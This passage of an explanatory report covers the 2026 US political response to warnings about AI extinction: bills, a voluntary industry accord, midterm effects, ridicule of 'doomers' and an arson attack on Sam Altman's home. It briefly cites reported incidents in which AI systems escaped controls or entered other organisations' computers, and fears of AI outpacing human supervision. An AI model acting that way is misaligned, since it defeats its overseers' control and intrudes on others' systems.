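The response to Coxon's thread is easier to trace to fear of extinction. Palisade Research received unexpected donations, and people questioned lawmakers. Two parents approached Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, at his daughter's hockey game to ask what was going on. He told the Wall Street Journal, in the article republished by the Hindustan Times, that many people had sent him the Journal's story about Coxon and asked what Congress was doing.

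Wright (2026) reports in *‘Runaway Industrialization’ Could Make Earth Inhospitable, OpenAI Researcher Warns* that another insider, safety researcher Bilal Chughtai, announced on 14 September that he had left Google DeepMind. His statement, "I earnestly believe that AI has the potential to kill us all", closely resembles the most widely shared line of Coxon's thread.

Groups from outside the AI field also took up the cause. In its petition *Congress*, the American environmental group Food & Water Watch asks legislators to pass Sanders's bill and says top AI scientists put the chance of AI wiping out humanity above 10 per cent. In early December, a new group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign costing at least $1 million to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s.

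### What politicians did

Sanders and the Texas Democrat Greg Casar proposed the most drastic response, a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that employees of leading AI companies, including an OpenAI researcher and a Google DeepMind software engineer, endorsed the bill, but that it had little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress.

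The scope of a superintelligence ban depends on how it defines superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), the House bill covers AI that surpasses people in most fields, as well as any system able to destroy or disempower humanity. An AI that was only as capable as people would therefore fall under the summary's definition but not necessarily under the bill's.

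On 14 September, Trump dismissed the fuss over AI on Truth Social as a hoax by the radical left and compared it to warnings about global warming, the Polish news site Interia reports. He also argued that China had no intention of slowing down. The next day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Congress as lacking a consensus. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged that the chance to act before November's midterm elections was essentially gone.

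Yet on 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

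After a White House meeting on 3 December, the administration said the accord's signers had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The added deadlines make it easier to check whether a company has kept its word, but the accord remains voluntary.

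The midterms on 3 November gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI policy. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice. In June, only 6 per cent had put AI among their two most important issues. The figures are not comparable, because a major factor need not be one of a voter's top two issues, and the exit poll combined AI with data centres. Voters passed more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centres, but Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* points out that opponents of data centres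 also object to higher electricity bills and noise.

By early December, Congress had three serious proposals besides the ban. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders and Casar | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new department has written rules |
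| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs; Republican Celeste Maloy | Place government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast AI capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Democrat Adam Schiff | Require approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Democrat Lori Trahan | Set up independent evaluation without binding federal safety standards |

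The last three would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues prefer the SAFE AI Act, partly because it would let the regulator stop companies from fully automating AI research. That power addresses the fear that AI systems will improve themselves faster than people can supervise. But most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and Maloy was the only Republican who formally supported any of the three.

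The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that lawmakers still disagreed about which ideas should become law and whether federal rules should override state rules. Trump could also veto any bill that reached him.

### How much of this came from viral attention?

Sanders announced his bill five days before Coxon posted, so the thread cannot have prompted it. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that his office justified it by citing incidents in which systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped controls or entered other organisations' computers. Other legislators had started earlier. Republican Jay Obernolte introduced a bill on advanced AI in June, and Gottheimer had also introduced bills before the parents at the hockey game questioned him.

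Politicians heard from the companies as well. Dario Amodei called for a slower pace four days after the thread, and Altman and Elon Musk supported him. A senator who dismisses a viral post might still take notice when company heads say they want limits. Amodei's essay may have been partly a response to the thread, in which case viral attention influenced Congress indirectly, but he also had the summer's incidents to respond to.

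By December, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had faced congressional hearings over an affair with a woman whom officials suspected of spying for China. The Associated Press reports that his testimony added to the sense of urgency about regulating AI, but the scandal concerned export controls and national security, not machines escaping human control.

The best evidence that the thread itself had an effect is that people mentioned the story about Coxon to Gottheimer. The Los Angeles Times also reports that possible presidential candidates hurried to publish AI plans in September, although the hacks and the company heads' statements also gave them reasons to do so. A researcher could learn more by counting how many letters and calls to congressional offices mentioned extinction, hacking, jobs or data centres on each day before and after 8 September. A jump in letters about extinction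 that evening would point to the thread, while a steady rise since July would point to the attack on Hugging Face.

### Ridicule and party politics

Public attention also exposed the people giving the warnings to ridicule. The label "doomer" covers both someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent and someone who is certain of it, so an opponent can use it to dismiss both without addressing their reasons. Even writers who take the danger seriously use the word as a reproach. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) says that AI leaders must be open about risks but must avoid "doomerism". A company head who expects a disaster would find it hard to do both.

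Ridicule may discourage people from speaking, but nobody has measured how often. The Wall Street Journal reported that an executive coach asked roughly a dozen chief executives of young technology companies about AI at an event, and none took the threat to humanity seriously. An employee at one of those companies who feared AI might well keep it to herself.

Some advocates had worried for years that their cause would become partisan. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord warned that it would be a disaster if protecting humanity's future became the cause of one political side. He was writing about every threat to human survival, including pandemics and nuclear war. When a cause belongs to one party, the other party's supporters have a reason to reject it regardless of the evidence.

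Trump's comparison with global warming is close to what Ord feared, and concern about extinction had risen among liberals but not conservatives since 2023. But the split is far from complete. In a September Politico poll, substantial shares of both Trump and Kamala Harris voters said they feared AI could destroy humanity. Steve Bannon agreed with Sanders that the United States should negotiate with China over AI, though Bannon wanted to start with sanctions. In November, members of both parties formed a House caucus on AI safety and innovation. One of its leaders, the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, has argued that his party should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast.

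Some politicisation was probably unavoidable once campaigners asked for laws, because people associate a bill with the politician who proposes it. For some conservatives, the fact that Sanders proposed a ban is a reason to oppose it.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 3.40 a.m. on 10 April 2026, a man threw a bottle with a burning rag at the metal gate of Altman's home in San Francisco. Security staff put out the fire. Police later detained Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's offices, which he had allegedly threatened to burn down. Thubron reports in *Man who vandalized Sam Altman's home claimed AI would end humanity* that Moreno-Gama faced a state charge of attempted murder and federal charges involving explosives and an unregistered firearm.

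The evidence of his motive is unusually direct. Officers found a document that advocated killing the heads of AI companies, listed names and addresses, and discussed "our impending extinction". Before the attack, he had told the makers of a podcast that AI would probably end the human race. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) describes an essay he published online, "A Eulogy for Man", which praises a warrior willing to kill for his ideas.

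He also had a slight link to PauseAI. The group said he had joined its public chat server about two years earlier, posted 34 messages and had no other involvement. A moderator had warned him about one ambiguous message. PauseAI condemned the attack and said violence was contrary to everything it stood for.

Two days later, police arrested two people over a shot apparently fired at Altman's property from a car. Thubron gives no motive for the shooting, so it should not count as evidence about AI warnings.

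Altman wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, but asked people to tone down their rhetoric and tactics, according to the Slovak report *Útok na šéfa OpenAI* from Topky.sk. He had used such rhetoric himself, once describing the worst outcome of AI as "lights-out for all of us".

### Should advocates soften their warnings?

Abrams, writing in July 2026, argues that apocalyptic language can make violence more likely because people who expect the end of the world tolerate greater risks and may support extreme acts to prevent it. Ordinary moral rules can seem less important when everyone's life is at stake. She cites the Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski, who killed people in the name of saving humanity from technology, the Islamic State, and white supremacists who hope to hasten society's collapse. She also mentions the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to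 see AI as a threat to humanity.

These cases show that apocalyptic belief can accompany violence, but not how often it causes violence. Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 per cent of Americans said they were living in the end times. That is more than 100 million people, and almost none of them attack anyone. Violent people may also look for a cause that suits them, and would have found another if they had never heard of AI.

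A warning that moves almost no one to violence could still lead to several attacks if it reaches tens of millions of people. Suppose, using invented figures, that one person in 100 million would attack an AI company without hearing an extinction warning, and that hearing one makes an attack ten times as likely. If 50 million people hear the warning, the expected number of attackers rises from 0.5 to 5.

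The main reply is that people should not soften a sincere warning because one person misused it. If Evan Hubinger believes there is a more than 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone, he would mislead the public by giving a lower figure. People need his estimate to decide whether they want companies to keep developing AI, and a firebomb attack does not change the evidence for it. If advocates had to keep quiet after every attack, one violent person could control what everyone else discusses.

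The reply defends honest estimates, but not every way of expressing them. An advocate can say that AI may kill everyone and add that violence is wrong and would not work, since attacking one executive would not stop his company or its rivals. She can also avoid presenting particular people as murderers without understating the danger. Abrams also supports openness about risks, which she calls "absolutely necessary," and says that company leaders who use apocalyptic language should also develop their products carefully.

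PauseAI argues that frightened people are more likely to act alone if they have no peaceful way to object. On this view, a campaign that offers petitions and protests could prevent violence even while spreading the belief that motivated the attack. That may be true of many people, but Moreno-Gama had been on the group's server for about two years. In December 2025 he wrote there that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that he would be banned for calling for violence.
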